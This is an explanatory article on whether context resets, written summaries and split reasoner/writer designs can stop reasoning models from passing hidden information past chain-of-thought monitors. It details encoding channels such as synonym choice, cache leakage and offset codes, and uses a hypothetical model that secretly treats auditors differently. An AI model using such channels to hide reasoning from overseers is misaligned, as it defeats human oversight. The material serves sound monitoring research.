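# Limiting what a reasoning model can remember: context resets, written summaries and separate reasoning and answering models

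## How a model could carry information its readers do not see

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The model builds on this text as it works, and people or automated monitors read it to find out what the model is doing. This monitoring has a weakness, because the text might carry information that the model can use but its readers cannot see. The model could then pass it from one step of a task to a later one without any reader noticing.

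One family of countermeasures restricts what the later steps can read. A developer can delete the model's working text partway through a task, or pass on only a short summary of it. The developer can also hide the original question from the part of the system that writes the answer, split the task among separate instances, or have one model reason and another answer. Several of these designs began as ways to save computation, and their makers never tested them against hidden encodings. How much they could achieve depends on how a language model retains information.

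### Tokens, passes and the cache

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it runs its network once from the bottom layer to the top, which is called a forward pass. Its context is everything it can read during that pass: the instructions, the question and whatever it has written so far. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on models that reason without words, describes the steps of a pass. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn transforms these vectors. The system converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one token from those probabilities and adds it to the context for the next pass. The draw discards almost everything the final vector held.

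Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model, and $\oplus$ means adding the new token to the end. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they may add one word to the board each time. They can still solve long problems by writing intermediate results on the board. But the mental arithmetic they do in each ten seconds doesn't appear there, and they could use abbreviations that only they understand.

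To avoid reprocessing the whole context at every pass, systems store some internal results for each earlier token in a key-value cache. The model uses this cache when processing later tokens through attention, the operation by which one position in a text draws on the positions before it. Levy and colleagues point out that in an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture, the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens.

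That holds only while the tokens are still in the context. If a system deletes a paragraph but keeps the cache entries for the sentences that followed it, those entries can still contain information from the paragraph, because the network computed them with the paragraph in context. A context reset, in the strict sense, therefore deletes both the earlier reasoning and its cache and continues from a fresh prompt.

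### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Inside a transformer, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, through attention, and upwards through the layers. Once a result has reached the top layer, it can get back to the bottom only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its safety argument on this limit, arguing that a model must write down some of its reasoning when a task requires a long enough chain of dependent steps.

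*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest run of dependent operations between one readable point and the next. The paper computes it by breaking the network into elementary operations with at most two inputs and looking for the longest path. Depth is different from the amount of work. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four of them can happen at once, then two, then one, so the depth is three.

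Hand-calculated upper bounds on depth for Google's Gemma 3 models at full context length are 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The length of the text accounts for only about 340 of the larger figure. With $L$ layers, vectors of width $D$ and $T$ tokens, a transformer's depth grows as $L(\log T + \log D)$. A recurrent network passes internal state directly from one token to the next, so its depth grows as $(L+T)\log D$, which increases linearly with the number of tokens. A persistent memory made of unreadable vectors removes the limit. The bounds above are maximums, and they don't measure how much useful thinking a trained model does within them.

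Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) sharpened the definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They showed that compressing the context into a written summary, storing notes as text and exchanging text between agents all leave the depth at that of a single forward pass. Opaque memories increase the depth in proportion to the longest chain of such memories. A written summary passed across a reset therefore gives a model no extra room for long unwritten reasoning.

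Their measure, however, counts text as readable based on its origin, whether or not anyone can read it. Tokens qualify if the model learned them from human writing and still uses them as text, even when later training has turned the chain of thought to gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this definition so that a developer can work out the depth before training starts. Low depth therefore shows only that long reasoning must go through tokens, not that a reader can follow them. Reasoning that the model uses but a reader cannot follow is called encoded reasoning.

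In 2023, three conjectures circulated as the "translucent thoughts" hypotheses. They held that the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks would have language models at their core, that no such model could find an effective plan to defeat humanity within one forward pass, and that models would therefore do their complex reasoning by writing English. The hypotheses were given a probability of about 20%, conditional on such systems arriving before 2030. If they were right, dangerous planning would have to pass through text, and it would matter a great deal whether text could carry information that people cannot read. One proposal at the time was to alter a model's output enough to provably limit what the model could send itself.

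Since then, the amount of reasoning that fits into one pass has grown. Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (2026) that OpenAI's Astra model sends tokens through the same block of layers several times without writing anything down in between. OpenAI's chief scientist put its computational depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this could still be two or three times the depth of the company's previous models. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that Astra appears to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". The bottleneck argument still holds, but for fewer tasks than before.

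### Four routes from an early step to a later one

A small example makes the routes easier to see. A model has to add eight numbers: 14, 27, 9, 33, 18, 41, 6 and 22. It takes them two at a time and writes down the running total after each step: 41, 83, 142, 170. The prompt also mentions that the list comes from an auditor. Suppose that training has left the model with a habit of treating auditors' requests differently in the last step, and of never letting this show. The last step then depends on one extra yes-or-no fact, whether an auditor is asking, and the fact has to get there unseen. (A current model could do this sum in its head. The four steps stand in for a task long enough to need them.)

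The most obvious route is the plain meaning of the text. The model passes on the running totals this way, and it could pass on the extra fact too by writing in step one that the list was for an auditor, where any reader would see it. A good restriction leaves this route open because it is the one monitors can watch.

Step one could also carry the fact without mentioning auditors, if an otherwise arbitrary choice, such as which of two synonyms the model uses, depends on the fact. The choice can also involve more than wording. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, built codes from the kinds of reasoning move a model makes, and these survived paraphrase better than keyword codes.

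A model can carry information in its cached internal results without changing any of the text it writes. As the network processes the prompt, it forms an internal representation of "auditor" and stores it in the cache, where attention can retrieve it four steps later. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, cites experiments in which models benefited from a chain of thought made only of meaningless filler, because the extra positions gave the network room to compute. Information in the cache only moves up through the layers, so this route cannot support a long chain of dependent steps, but carrying a single yes-or-no fact doesn't require one.

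The prompt is normally still in the context at the last step, so the model can read the question again and does not need a code. A code becomes useful when the question has left the context, or when the extra fact took so many steps to establish that the model could not repeat them in one pass at the last step.

The same information can reach the model by more than one route, so a restriction that blocks only one may not be enough. If a developer deletes the earlier reasoning and its cache but repeats the question in the fresh prompt, the model can still learn about the auditor from the prompt.

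### Encoder, carrier and reader

A hidden choice in the text can work as memory only if there is an encoder, a carrier and a reader. The encoder turns the fact into a choice. The carrier holds that choice and must still exist when the later step runs. The reader decodes the choice and acts on the fact.

According to Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, hidden reasoning requires the encoder to work out an intermediate result and embed it in coherent text about something else, all in a single forward pass. The task in the auditor example is easier because the model knows the fact from the start and only has to hide it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes hiding known information, which it calls steganographic messaging, from steganographic reasoning. The example would involve steganographic reasoning if the model also kept the running total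 hidden and updated it from step to step beneath an unrelated text.

Whether a text hides information depends on who is reading it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) measures this as the gap between how much a text helps its intended receiver and how much it helps an overseer. To check the measure, the researchers encoded a growing share of the words in some reasoning traces with a simple letter cipher. With a 14-billion-parameter model as the overseer, the gap was 0 when no words were encoded and 1 when all of them were. With a 3-billion-parameter overseer, the gap fell below zero at low levels of encoding, because the weaker model had more to gain from the text than the receiver did. A gap of zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was the overseer.

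When one model does all the work, its weights supply both the encoder and the reader, and training can improve the two together. A context reset leaves this pairing intact. The model that wakes up to a fresh prompt has the same weights as before, so any code that survives in the carried state, the text that crosses the reset, will still find its reader. Other designs go after the reader instead:

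| Design | Part under attack | What the auditor example then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Context reset | Carrier: earlier text and its cache disappear | The carried state or the repeated question must hold the fact |
| Written summary | Carrier: only a short text gets through | The summary must hold it, in words or in code |
| Answering from the reasoning alone | Carrier: the question disappears | The chain of thought must hold it |
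| Sub-questions in separate contexts | Carrier: each instance sees only its own part | The fact must sit in the part that reaches the last step |
| Separate reasoner and writer | Reader: another model writes the answer | The writer must know the reasoner's code |
| Frozen model as reader | Reader: its weights do not change in training | The code must be one it could already read |

These pairings are inferences from how the designs work, not test results. Developers can also target the carrier by adding a paraphraser, a model that rewrites text in other words, to most of the designs above.

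None of them changes the encoder. The direct way to change it is to reward legible reasoning in training, but Schulz warns that this can backfire. If a monitor penalises everything that looks suspicious, only reasoning that looks innocent escapes the penalty, whether or not it is innocent.

### Three forms of encoded reasoning

Schulz sorts encoded reasoning into linguistic drift, steganography and alien reasoning. In linguistic drift the model develops its own language or shorthand, and the chain of thought reads like a foreign tongue. In steganography the text looks perfectly normal and the real content sits in details such as word choice. Alien reasoning uses ordinary words for concepts that people do not have. Schulz compares it to a layperson reading a proof in some very abstract branch of mathematics, except that here no easy translation exists. (Adding eight numbers gives no scope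 for it.)

The three forms differ in whether a reader can tell that the text contains something they do not understand, and whether they could follow the reasoning if the model explained it as clearly as possible. In steganography, the reader cannot tell. In linguistic drift, the reader notices something odd and could follow a clear explanation. In alien reasoning, even the clearest explanation would not help. Schulz believes these forms cover every case but can overlap, since a model might hide alien concepts under normal-looking prose.

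An example from Levy and colleagues shows that the same text can be drift for one reader and steganography for another. They imagine a procedure that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but writes every number ten too high and subtracts the ten when it reads the number back. It works as well as the original. Applied to the auditor's list, the written totals would be 51, 93, 152 and 180, and the model would still report 170. Someone who checks the additions would see at once that something is off and would understand the trick if told, so by Schulz's questions this is drift. It is steganography for a reader who only skims, because the totals look plausible and raise no suspicion.

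Different pressures probably favour different forms. Length penalties encourage compression, which Schulz expects to end in drift if developers push it far enough. Evaluations of OpenAI's o3 had already found ordinary terms used in non-standard ways. Alien reasoning will probably come late, when human concepts have started to limit a model. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* reports no cases of steganographic reasoning in a production model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found no evidence of it in Astra, although Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

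### Leaving something out

A model can keep a fact from its readers without encoding anything. In the auditor example, the model's simplest option by far is to never mention the auditor and to reread the prompt in the last step. Every written total then means what it appears to mean. Levy and colleagues distinguish incomplete text from text whose words have a private meaning. They illustrate incompleteness with a procedure that computes two numbers of the sequence at a time and writes down only every other number. Decoding cannot recover the missing numbers, because the text does not contain them.

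Experiments can distinguish some of these cases. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) measures how the probability of a model's answer changes when its chain of thought is removed, paraphrased or replaced with reasoning of the same length from an unrelated task. If removing the text lowers that probability, the model relies on the text. This should happen with encoded reasoning, and paraphrasing should lower the probability too. With internalised reasoning, where the network does computation as it writes that the text does not show, the unrelated text should work nearly as well as the original. If the model had its answer before it began to write, removing the text should change little. The paraphrase test assumes that a code depends on the wording, so it could miss a code carried by the choice of reasoning steps.

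Which restriction helps depends on whether the information is encoded in the text or left out of it. Rewriting the text, or giving it to a reader that does not know the code, can stop encoded information from getting through. Neither helps with an omitted fact if the last step can still see the prompt or cache that the fact came from.

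## Clearing the context between stretches of reasoning

The bluntest way to keep earlier reasoning from reaching later steps is to delete it, cache included, and let the model carry on from whatever is left. Delethink works like this. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Markovian Thinker* to make long reasoning cheaper. With ordinary attention, each new token draws on every earlier one, so the computing cost of a chain of thought grows with the square of its length. Delethink keeps the context short no matter how long the model reasons. (A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its present state and not on the path that led there.)

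### The procedure

The model receives a question $q$, which includes any system prompt and conversation history, and reasons as usual for up to $C$ tokens. This stretch is a chunk. If the model has not finished by then, the system deletes the context and builds a new prompt from the question and the last $m$ tokens of the chunk. The model reads this prompt and writes up to $C-m$ further tokens, and the cycle repeats until it finishes or reaches a cap of $I$ chunks. If $x_l$ is the prompt for chunk $l$ and $y_l$ is the text the model writes in it, then

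$$x_1 = q, \qquad x_l = q \oplus y_{l-1}[-m:] \quad \text{for } l \geq 2,$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts and $[-m:]$ picks out the last $m$ tokens. The longest possible chain of thought is

$$T_{\max} = C + (I-1)(C-m).$$

In the main experiments, $C$ was 8K tokens, $m$ was 4K tokens and $I$ was 5, which gives 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K tokens of reasoning. The context never held more than the question and 8K tokens of the model's own text.

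According to a footnote, the system also attaches the first hundred tokens of the first chunk to the question, because they may contain a plan. These tokens stay in the prompt for the rest of the task, although they are not in the formula. The carried state therefore consists of the question, those hundred tokens and the last 4K tokens.

Because $m$ is half of $C$, each chunk after the first adds 4K tokens, and exactly those 4K carry over to the next chunk. The model can reread a sentence around the 6,000th token until it has written about 12K tokens, when the second reset removes it. For the sentence's content to reach the fifth chunk, which starts at 20K, the model has to restate it in each of the second, third and fourth chunks.

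The procedure works on an untrained model, in the sense that nobody has prepared the model for resets, but Aghajohari and colleagues also used it in reinforcement learning. For each question the model produces a group of eight complete attempts. An attempt earns a reward $R$ of 1 if its final answer is correct and arrives within the budget, and 0 otherwise. Every token in every chunk of that attempt then gets the same score,

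$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely. A phrase at the end of the first chunk can thus gain probability because the answer came out right four chunks later, and in this way the model learns to leave itself useful text before a cut.

### Why the cache has to go as well

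At each reset, Delethink discards its whole cache of stored results and runs the network over the new prompt from the beginning, including the 4K tokens carried over. Keeping the stored results for those tokens would save work, but Aghajohari and colleagues explain that these results depended on the previous prompt, whereas the tokens now follow directly after the question. The re-encoding adds computation on the order of $m^2$ at each boundary. This amount does not grow with the length of the reasoning, and current systems process existing text much faster than they generate new text.

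For removing hidden information, re-encoding the remaining text matters more than deleting the rest, because old cache entries can still hold information from the deleted text. Recomputed entries can depend only on the question and the remaining text. Any result stored only in the old cache is lost unless the model can work it out again from the text it still has.

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured in *MEMENTO* how much information such leftover entries can hold. Their models reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The system then deletes the block but keeps the summary's cache entries, which the network computed while the block was still available. In one test with a trained 8-billion-parameter model, the system instead discarded the cache after every summary and recomputed it from the text of the question and summaries. The model still had access to the full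 block when it wrote each summary. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

Some of that drop may have occurred because the model had trained with the original entries rather than recomputed ones. Kontonis and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They placed a random five-digit passcode in a block and trained a small separate network to read the digits from the cache entries of nearby summaries, whose text had nothing to do with the passcode. The network got 60–70% of the digits right from the summary of that same block, compared with 10% for guessing. From the following summary, which the model wrote after the block had been removed, it got 26.7% right for the 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0% for a 32-billion-parameter one. From the summary before the block, it did no better than guessing.

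In a toy model with four layers, traces of the deleted block persisted for up to seven blocks. The leakage stayed constant during training while the model got better at its task, and Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the architecture produces the leakage without training. A probe that can read the digits doesn't prove that the model uses them, but the drop in accuracy suggests that it uses something in those entries that is missing from the text.

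Some designs use this route deliberately. In *AbridgeKV* (2026), the model keeps past blocks of reasoning as learned cache entries, which it has been trained to read. This saves memory, as Delethink does, but the information that later steps use from the earlier reasoning is then stored as numbers that no person can read.

### Why a sliding window is not a reset

Many models already use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the $w$ tokens before it. The open model Olmo 3 uses windows of 4,096 tokens in 24 of its 32 layers. Delethink's carryover is also 4K tokens, but Aghajohari and colleagues explain in an appendix why Delethink and sliding-window attention are different.

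A sliding window moves along within one uninterrupted run, without the system recomputing anything. When the model writes token 9,000, it cannot attend to token 3,000, but it can attend to token 6,000, and the network computed the stored results for token 6,000 when it could still attend to token 3,000. Each further layer can pass the information on by another window's width. Olmo 3's 24 layers with windows of 4,096 tokens could in principle relay information across about 98,000 tokens, even without its eight layers that attend to everything.

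The appendix illustrates this with eight tokens, A to H, where A and B are the question. Under a sliding window, the stored results for E and F still reflect C and D after C and D have left the window. The same is true of streaming attention, a variant that always keeps the question visible. Delethink stops after F, deletes everything and re-encodes A, B, E and F before it continues with G and H. C and D can then influence G only through which tokens were chosen as E and F.

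The two methods can be combined, since a model with sliding windows can reason in Delethink's chunks. Aghajohari and colleagues also mention a theoretical variant, which to their knowledge nobody had built, that would carry a fixed number of cache entries between chunks instead of text. It would bound the memory just as well, but it would let information pass between chunks without being written out, which the reset prevents.

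### How well models reason with most of their text deleted

The main training experiment used R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its larger R1. Aghajohari and colleagues trained three copies of it on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. The first copy worked in Delethink's five chunks, up to 24K tokens in all. The second wrote an unbroken chain of thought of up to 24K tokens, and the third wrote one of up to 8K.

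On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, the copy with resets scored higher than the unbroken 24K copy. On doctoral-level science questions and programming problems, which the training had not covered, it scored the same or slightly higher. The 8K copy scored 5.5% lower than the copy with resets, so the model was using the reasoning it spread over several chunks. In the conference version of the paper, however, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark performance of the two 24K methods as the same. That seems the safer reading, since these competitions have few problems and the researchers used AIME 2024 to choose which checkpoint of each model to evaluate.

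The copies trained without resets stopped improving at about the length they had trained on, while the copy trained with resets kept improving past the 24K limit, up to 128K tokens. Part of this difference may arise because the context no longer shows how much the model has written after a reset, so the model may continue as if it had plenty of room. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect this because 8K chunks also raised the score of the 24K copy trained without resets by almost four points, without further training, and the effect vanished with 16K chunks.

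They then continued training the copy with resets on harder problems, giving it 23 chunks and a budget of 96K tokens. After 150 more steps, it solved 49% of the AIME 2024 problems, using 36K tokens on average.

#### Smaller chunks and smaller carryovers

To test how little context is enough, the researchers repeated the 24K training with chunks of 4K and 2K tokens, again carrying over half. By the length formula, this takes 11 chunks at 4K and 23 at 2K. The 4K version did slightly worse than the 8K one. The 2K version started much lower and stayed behind both, but still ended up better than the model before training. Without training, models with 2K chunks almost never reached a final answer within the budget.

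A separate test on models not trained to reason in chunks used 8K chunks and varied the carryover from 1K to 7K. Accuracy hardly changed for R1-Distill models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did noticeably better with a larger carryover on the two AIME sets and on programming. It had been trained with a context of 256K tokens, and its reasoning on those tasks was longer. With 4K chunks, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model also began to need a larger carryover, so whether a short carryover is enough depends on both the model and the chunk size.

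#### Models that never trained with resets

The R1-Distill models coped well with resets that nobody had prepared them for. The accuracies below, in per cent, come from the conference version.

| Model | Reasoning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Unbroken, 32K | 28.2 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| | Delethink | 37.6 | 29.7 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill 7B | Unbroken, 32K | 53.1 | 39.3 | 49.5 |
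| | Delethink | 64.8 | 47.5 | 50.1 |
| R1-Distill 14B | Unbroken, 32K | 68.9 | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| | Delethink | 72.6 | 52.5 | 57.5 |

Longer reasoning may explain some of the large gains on mathematics, so they do not show that clearing the context itself improves reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues note that the smallest model gained its nine points on AIME 2024 while extending its reasoning to 128K tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model gained even more on both competitions, but the largest model gained only 3.7 points on AIME 2024 and scored slightly lower in the other two columns.

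Aghajohari and colleagues lacked the resources to train larger models, but they ran Delethink without training on two: Qwen3 30B-A3B and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With 16K chunks, Qwen3 did as well as it did with unbroken reasoning, and GPT-OSS did almost as well. With 8K chunks, both fell behind. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3 solved 139 problems with resets and 139 without, but only 121 of these were the same problems. Some of that difference is presumably chance, but resets may also change which problems a model can solve.

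#### Crosswords

The researchers also tested the method on crosswords, where they expected it to fail because a solver has to remember the words already found. Resets made little difference to either large model on 7×7 grids, but both models did worse with resets on 14×14 grids. For Qwen3 with 16K chunks, the share of correct words differed by half a percentage point between the two methods on the small grids. On the large grids, it was 4.5 points lower with resets and below 25% with either method.

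Aghajohari and colleagues attribute this to the size of the state, which can exceed what the carryover holds. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a 14×14 grid has only 196 squares and a carryover of 8K tokens has room to write it out many times. An untrained model also can't predict when a cut is coming, so nothing prompts it to copy out the grid just before. Training might therefore recover some of the loss, but no one trained a model on crosswords to test this.

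### Why deletion costs so little, and where it costs more

Research on removing entries from the cache offers a partial explanation. *Random Attention* (2026) compares methods for choosing which cache entries to drop during long reasoning. Dropping entries from the prompt does the most harm. Once every method keeps the prompt, most of the differences between them disappear, and even a random selection of the remaining entries works, because reasoning text is so redundant. Delethink always keeps the question, and a model that keeps repeating its intermediate results will usually have a copy of them in the last few thousand tokens. The evidence is indirect, because dropping individual entries leaves the others unchanged, while a reset does not.

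A model's earlier reasoning is only partly redundant. *AbridgeKV* reports that a model tends to recompute a needed result after the system has dropped it, and that its output gets longer. With R-KV, a method that keeps only part of the cache, models wrote 40–69% more tokens than with the full cache, which offset much of the saving.

Sometimes the deleted history was only a distraction. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) trained models on logic tasks in which a complete description of the current state was available. Models that saw only this state did better than models that also saw the history leading up to it, probably because the extra text led them to learn accidental patterns. Crosswords are the opposite case, because the model has to keep the state up to date itself.

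*Reasoning Cache* (2026) raises doubts about Delethink's choice of what to carry. It used an untrained version of Delethink as a baseline on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the baseline scored lower at every token budget than a method that carries written summaries. One reason was that Delethink stops once the model has given an answer, while the other method can keep refining. The other was that the model had not trained on anything like a prompt that ends in a raw fragment of reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is built to follow instructions rather than produce long chains of thought, which may be why it did worse with Delethink than the reasoning models had.

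Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *InftyThink+* that cuts at a fixed token count ignore the structure of the reasoning and can fall in the middle of a calculation. Their models end each stretch of reasoning themselves and carry summaries into the next. They trained models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, so the successor's models are not much larger than the original's. Kontonis and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to reason in blocks, but their system keeps the summaries' cache entries, so it never fully resets the context.

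### What it costs to run

If attention over $n$ tokens of reasoning takes $n^2$ operations, an unbroken chain $S$ times as long takes $n^2S^2$. With $C = n$ and $m = n/2$, Delethink needs about $2S$ chunks of $n^2$ operations each, or $2n^2S$ in total, which grows in proportion to the length. Its cache stays at $n$ tokens, while an unbroken chain's cache grows to $nS$. At a million tokens, the unbroken chain's cache would fill a whole Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, even for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

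The factor of two arises because the network processes each token once when the model writes it and again after the next reset. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Delethink therefore needs slightly more operations than reasoning without resets up to roughly 30K tokens, but 17 times fewer at a million tokens. Speed also depends on memory, because a smaller cache lets a chip handle more requests at once. Even at 24K tokens, a training step took 215 seconds with resets and 248.5 without, because faster generation more than made up for a slower update of the weights.

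For reasoning that averages about 96K tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training the same small model would take 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 without it. An H100-month is one H100 chip running for a month. They projected these figures from measured step times and did not train without Delethink at that length because they lacked the resources.

Most safeguards require extra computation, and developers have to be persuaded to use them. Context resets reduce computation on long tasks, so a developer might adopt them for that reason alone, regardless of their effect on oversight.

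### What a reset blocks and what it lets through

Delethink was designed for efficiency. Its evaluations measured accuracy, speed and memory use, but did not test whether a model could pass hidden information across a reset. Any effect on encoded reasoning therefore has to be inferred from the procedure.

Clearing the context should stop anything that exists only in cached results from passing between chunks, as long as the system re-encodes the kept tokens. Within an 8K-token chunk, the model still has its normal cache and can use filler text or unwritten intermediate results as freely as any other model.

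A reset also removes any codes in the deleted text. This matters most for a code that spreads a message thinly, for instance as a slight bias in word choice over many pages. The model needs all those pages in view to decode the message, but under Delethink it never sees more than 8K tokens of its own writing. It could collect the pieces as it goes and hide the running result in newer text, but it would have to do this in every chunk, and one failure would lose the message. Updating a hidden result from chunk to chunk requires steganographic reasoning, which would be harder than holding on to a known fact.

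A model with the same weights reads the carryover's tokens unchanged and in the same order. Choices between synonyms therefore survive, as do codes in the order of the reasoning steps and private conventions such as writing every running total ten too high. Aghajohari and colleagues compare 8K tokens to nearly 20 textbook pages, so the carryover amounts to about ten pages of the model's own prose, far more than it needs to pass on a yes-or-no fact.

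The first hundred tokens appear in every later prompt, so a code the model placed there would never need restating. But the model writes them before it has done much work, so they can leak little beyond what it read in the question, and the question is in every later prompt anyway, as in the auditor example.

A developer could shrink the carryover. In the tests without training, the R1-Distill models did about as well with 1K tokens as with 4K, but Qwen3 would have lost accuracy. A shorter carryover still has room for a small code, and it may also encourage compression. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that a model with limited context "may learn tokens that encapsulate broader ideas to save space". They present this as a possible route to more abstract reasoning, but someone monitoring the model would see it as linguistic drift.

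Aghajohari and colleagues did nothing in training to discourage such drift. They rewarded only correct answers and switched off the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its original way of writing. Even so, the traces they published from around chunk boundaries are in ordinary, rather rambling English. A few samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't show what longer training would do to a larger one, and they think the effect might appear only in reinforcement learning at large scale.

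The reset gives an overseer a fixed place to intervene. Each chunk passes plain text of known length to the next, and the system has to stop and assemble that text before the model can continue. A monitor could read it at that point, or a paraphraser could rewrite it, though Delethink passes it on word for word.

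## Passing on only a written summary

A written summary passes on less than Delethink's word-for-word carryover. It rewords the reasoning, so a code that depended on the original wording is lost unless the summary recreates it. It also omits most of the details, which removes most of any code spread over many small choices. Whoever writes the summary determines what survives, and in most systems that is the reasoning model itself.

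### How InftyThink works

Yan and colleagues introduced InftyThink, the predecessor of InftyThink+, in 2025. The model receives a question $q$, reasons for a few thousand tokens, writes a summary and stops. The system then builds a fresh prompt from the question and the summary and discards everything else, cache included. The model reasons on from there, writes a new summary that replaces the old one, and so on until it writes a conclusion instead. If $r_i$ is the reasoning in round $i$, $s_i$ the summary and $c$ the conclusion, the rounds look like this:

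$$q \to r_1, s_1 \qquad q \oplus s_{i-1} \to r_i, s_i \qquad q \oplus s_{n-1} \to r_n, c$$

A detail from the first round can reach the last only if every summary in between repeats it. The model decides when to end a round, and if it finishes the problem in the first one, it never writes a summary. Yan and colleagues capped the number of rounds at ten.

Models don't work this way without training, so the researchers converted an existing dataset, OpenR1-Math, which holds 220,000 mathematical solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They cut each solution into segments of at most 4K tokens, always at the end of a sentence or paragraph. Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, then summarised the reasoning up to each cut. Every segment became a training example of its own, which made 333,000 in all, or about one and a half per solution. (More than half of the solutions were shorter than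 4K tokens and needed no summary.)

Llama had access to all the earlier segments when it wrote each summary. The trained model gets only its previous summary and the current segment, so the examples it learns from may contain details it would not have had. For InftyThink+, Yan and colleagues removed this mismatch by giving the summariser only what the model would have. They also limited the summaries in the training data to 1K tokens, a quarter of Delethink's usual carryover.

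### Accuracy, length and time

The researchers trained each base model twice, once on the original solutions and once on the converted ones. The averages below cover MATH500 (500 competition problems of mixed difficulty), AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, with each problem counting equally.

| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy (%) | Tokens (thousands) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Unbroken | 74.8 | 5.99 | 1.69 |
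| | Summaries | 78.9 | 6.75 | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unbroken | 68.5 | 7.27 | 3.55 |
| | Summaries | 70.8 | 7.97 | 3.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Unbroken | 82.1 | 5.33 | 2.37 |
| | Summaries | 82.2 | 5.55 | 2.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Unbroken | 85.7 | 4.14 | 3.04 |
| | Summaries | 86.9 | 4.99 | 2.58 |

With summaries, the models wrote 4–21% more tokens but finished sooner, because they had less text to attend to for each token. Accuracy improved most for the small models. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 32.9% to 44.0% on AIME 2024. The two largest models scored slightly lower on MATH500 with summaries than without.

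Only part of the gain came from having more room to reason. The unbroken runs stopped at 16K tokens, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, hit that limit in 32% of its attempts at AIME 2024. Doubling the limit raised its score from 16.0% to 18.8%, compared with 26.0% when it used summaries.

Yan and colleagues expect that a poor summary will lose information that later rounds need, and that stopping and restarting the reasoning may hurt performance on some problems. On the 7-billion-parameter model, limits of 2K, 4K and 6K tokens per segment all beat unbroken reasoning, and none was clearly better than the others.

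### Three possible summarisers

The reasoning model, a frozen copy of it, or a different model can write the summary. InftyThink trains the reasoning model to summarise its own work. To test whether this training was necessary, the researchers also tried prompting alone. They interrupted R1-Distill 1.5B every 4K tokens, had a second model write a summary, and told the reasoner to continue from it. In one version, the second model was also R1-Distill 1.5B, which is close to using a frozen copy because neither was trained to work with the other.

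| Who writes the summary | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (unbroken reasoning) | 85.5 | 24.8 | 34.7 |
| The reasoner, after InftyThink training | 88.1 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, by prompting | 83.6 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, by prompting | 83.0 | 20.5 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, by prompting | 84.1 | 26.7 | 31.9 |

Training the reasoner to summarise gave the best result on all three tests. Among the prompted summarisers, a copy of the reasoner did no better overall than a different model. The copy did well on AIME but badly on the science questions, where even a different model of the same size beat it by four points. The six-point gap between the two small summarisers on AIME 2024 may not mean much because the test is so small.

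InftyThink+ adds reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues scored each whole attempt by its final answer, as in Delethink's training, so training shaped the summaries as well as the reasoning. This raised R1-Distill 1.5B's score on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 50.9%. Training the same model on unbroken reasoning raised its score from 26.7% to 38.8%.

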